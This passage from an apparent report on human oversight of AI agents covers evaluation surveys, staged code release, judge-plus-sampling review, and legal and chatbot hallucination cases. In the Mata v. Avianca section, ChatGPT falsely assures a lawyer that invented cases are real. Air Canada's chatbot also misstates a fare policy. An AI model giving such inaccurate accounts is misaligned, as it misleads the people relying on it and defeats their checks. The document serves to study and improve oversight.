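The most detailed evidence about deployed agents comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, and they base their main results on the 86 who had an agent in production or a pilot. The survey ran from July to October 2025. Only 31 of the 86 answered the question about how they evaluate the agent:

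| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| People check outputs | 74% |
| An LLM judge | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |
| An LLM judge together with people | 39% |

With so few answers, the 74% could easily have been anywhere from 57% to 86% even in a random sample, and this sample came partly from the researchers' own networks. The 74% also doesn't measure how much people check, because a team could give this answer whether its experts read every output or ten a week. The researchers count both experts and end users as checkers.

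The interviewed teams relied on people where they had no quick automatic test, as in customer support, human resources and compliance. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known answers) and judged changes from user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions. Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. Usually, the judge scored its confidence in each output, an expert reviewed the doubtful ones, and the team also checked a random share of the rest. This is a version of the triage and sampling described above, but Pan and colleagues don't report how many errors it catches. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) considers current use of such judges ad hoc and proposes a formula for the size of the human sample, with more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly.

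Teams also limited how much an agent could do before a person stepped in. In the survey, 68% of agents ran for at most ten steps and 47% for fewer than five. Those limits may have changed quickly. In another survey, presented at the AI Engineer World's Fair, the share of agent builders who let their agents change data as well as read it rose from 52% to 89% (AI Engineer, 2026). The share who use agents at all roughly doubled, to 95%, which the presenter thought was high.

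A larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* (1,340 respondents, late 2025), suggests that companies record more than they check. Human review (59.8%) and LLM judges (53.3%) were about as common as in Pan's survey. But 89% of organisations kept some record of what their agents did, while only 52.4% tested them on prepared examples and 37.3% evaluated live outputs. Among those with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells tools for recording and evaluating agents, and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so other industries may differ.

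Regulation seems to have some effect on checking. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), another survey by a vendor, 42% of regulated enterprises planned to add approvals and review controls, compared with 16% of unregulated ones. These are only plans, and a company that already had such controls would have no reason to plan them.

### Software delivery

Programmers were running work through gates long before language models, so software has the most developed version of this system. It matters more now that agents write so much of the code. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* puts the share of surveyed organisations that use coding agents for production code at 86%, and 42% trust them to lead development work under human oversight. A careful team handles an agent's change roughly like this:

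1. The agent works on a copy of the code and has no access to the live system.
2. Software compiles the change and runs the tests. If any test fails, nobody can merge the change.
3. A person who did not request the change reads it and approves it or sends it back.
4. The team releases the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and compares its failures with those of the old version. If nothing looks wrong, it moves to 10% and then to everyone.
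5. If failures rise at any point, the team rolls back, which means that it returns users to the previous version.

Testing, review and staged release each catch problems that the others miss. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A reviewer can object that the change solves the wrong problem. Staged release exposes the code to real users, who make requests that nobody would have written as tests.

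Suppose the service handles 100,000 requests a day, of which 0.5% normally fail, and the new version breaks another 2%. Releasing it to everyone would cause about 2,000 extra failures a day. At the 1% stage, the team would see about 25 failures in 1,000 requests instead of the usual five, so it would notice the problem after only about 20 extra failures. If the new version breaks only one request in a thousand, it adds about one failure to the usual five, and the team probably won't notice until the wider release.

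A staged release also depends on the team noticing failures, and an error count that includes crashes may not include a deadline that is wrong by a day. Rolling back restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one did. The team can't retrieve an email sent to a supplier and may not be able to restore deleted data, so irreversible actions need their own approval even when rollback is easy.

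Pan and colleagues found several ways that teams keep an agent from changing the live system directly. One team's agent could only read production data and write bug reports for engineers. Others ran the agent's changes in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and applied fixed rules before any changes left it. At another company, the agent suggested repairs to live services and engineers carried them out.

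A new model version also needs a staged release, even when nobody has changed the program around it. Pan and colleagues describe a team that kept older models running alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. The contract company could run the old and new versions on the same 120 contracts and have a program list every difference. If the versions disagree on eight entries, the lawyer reads those eight clauses before the switch. The list won't include errors that both versions make.

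### Insurance approval in a clinic

One of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed built an agent that helps clinicians obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but can't reorder them or add others. A model then scores its confidence in each response. Medical experts receive the responses with low scores and a random sample of the rest.

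Preparing the checks was a large part of the work. No public collection of such cases was available, so gathering and labelling examples took months. Unlike a programmer, who learns within minutes that a test has failed, the team may learn of a mistake only when the insurer refuses to pay or a patient's approval is late.

The clinic therefore depends heavily on the random sample. Suppose it handles 200 requests a day, the judge is confident about 160 of them, and experts read a random 5% of those, or eight a day. If 1% of the confident responses are wrong, and the experts recognise every error they see, they will find one about every 12 or 13 working days. If a model upgrade doubles the error rate, they will find one about every six, and it could take them months to be sure that the rate has changed. A clinic that needs to know sooner has to have more responses read, at least for a few weeks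 after each upgrade.

### Legal filings

Before filing a brief, a lawyer should look up each cited decision in a legal database, read it, and confirm that it supports the argument. In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it. The best-known failure of this system is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury suit against an airline. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched a brief with ChatGPT, which invented several decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court.

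The judge's account, Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, together with later reports, reveals at least four points at which somebody could have stopped the error:

- **The research.** Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in Westlaw and Lexis, two legal databases, but he did not look there, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, a Korean column on AI and law. He did search for the full text of one case, *Varghese*, and could not find it.
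- **The signature.** LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the document was true. He had read it for style and grammar and had not looked up a single case, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years.
- **The other side's reply.** Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not locate. LoDuca forwarded the reply to Schwartz without reading it.
- **The court's order.** The judge told LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz prepared an affidavit with excerpts, and LoDuca looked it over and signed.

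Asking ChatGPT about its own citations gave Schwartz no independent evidence that the cases existed. His search for *Varghese* did provide independent evidence, and it correctly failed to find the case. Castel couldn't tell whether Schwartz made that search before the first filing or only before the affidavit, but either way he submitted something to the court afterwards. The lawyers had no rule that a failed search stops the filing, and no second person who would enforce it.

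They also stood by the fake cases until late May. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had come clean soon after the other side's reply. The penalty was $5,000, and according to Justia's *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), the lawyers also had to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The lawyers' own counsel accidentally included three of the fake cases in the table of authorities of a brief about the sanctions, then caught the mistake.

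Additional AI review does not replace human checking. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Fourteen of the 60 cited cases did not exist. After two more filings with fake citations, the judge entered a default judgment in February 2026, so the lawyer's client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The output of specialist tools needs checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

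Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 near the end of December 2025. Charlotin reported 1,398 in early May 2026, and Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, reported 2,184 by 10 October. The database grew by about five entries a day in both periods, a roughly steady pace.

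Of the database's 1,492 US entries, 885 concern people who represented themselves. Vaquill counts 587 that involve a lawyer: four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October. Of those 587, 116 led to a professional sanction, and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. The sums include both penalties and the other side's legal fees. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers prepared with AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed, so the database can't provide an error rate.

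Courts, the last check, can also fail to catch false citations. Charlotin lists a case in which Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order over fabricated and misrepresented case law, and another in which a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist.

### A chatbot and a consultants' report

A company can't have a person read every chatbot reply before the customer does, so it needs checks elsewhere. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a British Columbia tribunal decision, the chatbot suggested that he could apply for the lower fare after travelling. The reply linked to a page of the airline's website that contradicted it, according to DWW. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so the chatbot may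 not have been a language model, but a company would need the same checks for one.

Air Canada had the correct rule in writing, and its chatbot linked to it. Before release, the airline could have asked the chatbot common questions about each policy and compared the answers with the policy pages, then repeated the test whenever the chatbot or the pages changed. Whoever is responsible for the bereavement policy, rather than the website team, should decide whether the answers about it are right.

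Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but still refused Moffatt the refund, according to Business Law Today. An update would protect later customers but would not compensate those already misled. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, according to a summary on Mondaq. The sum is small, but an airline gives the same answer to many people, and it could use stored conversations to find the others affected.

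In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm had to correct a report it had written for the government because the report cited papers and a court judgment that did not exist. 정 reports that the revised version dropped 14 of the 141 references and that Deloitte refunded part of its fee. Somebody at Deloitte should have looked up every reference before delivery. At two minutes each, that would have taken less than five hours.

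The client could have caught the problem with much less work by checking a random sample of the references. If all 14 deleted references were fake, looking up 20 of the 141 would have given about a 90% chance of finding at least one. A department that pays for a report can make such a check a condition of acceptance. A check by the recipient is especially useful because the recipient gains nothing when the consultants work faster.

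### Who is answerable?

In all these cases, people or companies were held responsible for what the software produced. Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

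A lawyer's main duty, to read the cases they submit, is an old one that doesn't depend on the tool. The judge in *Flycatcher* wrote that the lawyer would have broken Rule 11 just by submitting cases without reading them, whatever he believed about the software. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, as quoted by Vaquill, also requires managers to set clear policies on the use of generative AI, and makes the amount of verification depend on the tool and the task. Some courts have added verification to their own rules. According to UNC Law Library, a 2026 change to one US state's rules requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI but decided against it. In South Korea, a court administration task force proposed in March 2026 that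 judges be allowed to impose costs on the offending party, name the conduct in the judgment and refer lawyers for discipline.

People can be held responsible for mistakes that someone else made. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke the rules of professional conduct, but the judge fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

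The EU's AI Act sets more detailed duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires automatic logging of events while the system runs. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and normally to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that reads a company's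 own supplier contracts would probably not count as high-risk.

None of these rules sets a detection rate for the reviewer. A company can meet a duty to appoint a competent person with the power to stop the system, and that person may still miss half the errors. LoDuca, for example, was an experienced lawyer with full authority over what he signed. The duty makes a particular person answerable for errors and gives that person a reason to look for them. To measure how well the reviewer catches errors, the company can plant some or have a random sample read a second time, but it has to do this on its own initiative because the law mostly doesn't require it.

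### When review becomes a formality

Sceptics reply that human reviewers tend to approve output without properly checking it. A commentary on Mondaq calls the human in the loop a myth because there is too much output to review, qualified reviewers cost too much, and busy lawyers are inclined to accept citations that support their arguments. If a tool's only appeal is its speed, careful review removes much of the reason to buy it.

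In an extreme case, the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, a lawyer let other people use his electronic credentials to file papers that he had not written, reviewed or authorised, according to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out*. One brief still contained the chatbot's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text". Anyone who read the brief would have noticed this, and a simple program that searched for such phrases would have found it.

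The objection is right about many existing arrangements, but companies can control some of the causes, such as the number of approvals. A manager who gets 100 requests a day and gives each 30 seconds spends 50 minutes on them, enough time to review five requests for ten minutes each. 정 recommends having people check at the points where an error would cause a loss, such as when a document leaves the company, money or legal rights change hands, or somebody changes access permissions. Sampling is enough for internal notes. Automatic gates also help, since a lawyer shouldn't have to check whether a citation exists.

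An approval button records only that somebody pressed it. A form with fields for the notice period, the page where the lawyer found it, and whether an amendment changes it is hard to complete without opening the contract. 정 points out that an empty approval can hurt the company in a dispute, because the record shows that its reviewer failed to check. A useful record names the source the reviewer compared the output with and states what they changed or rejected.

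Counting rejections is also an easy way to check whether a reviewer is still reading the entries. Suppose random audits show that 2% of the entries reaching the lawyer contain errors, and the lawyer approves 500 in a row. A lawyer who catches 80% of errors would have rejected about eight of those entries, and the chance of rejecting none is about one in 3,000. Either the entries have improved or the lawyer has stopped reading, and a second lawyer can find out which by rereading some of them. The company should not set a quota for rejections, because a reviewer can always meet one by objecting to trivial points. It should count only the corrections that another person confirms.

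Finally, the reviewer needs time and the authority to reject the work. The local counsel in Delaware had little time and presumably little chance of delaying the filing. A rule that a brief must reach the signing lawyer two days before the deadline would have helped more than another reminder to check citations. The Mondaq commentary similarly advises firms not to promise much lower fees until they have worked out what review will cost. If the company budgets two hours of a lawyer's time for contracts that need ten, the report should list the contracts nobody has read.
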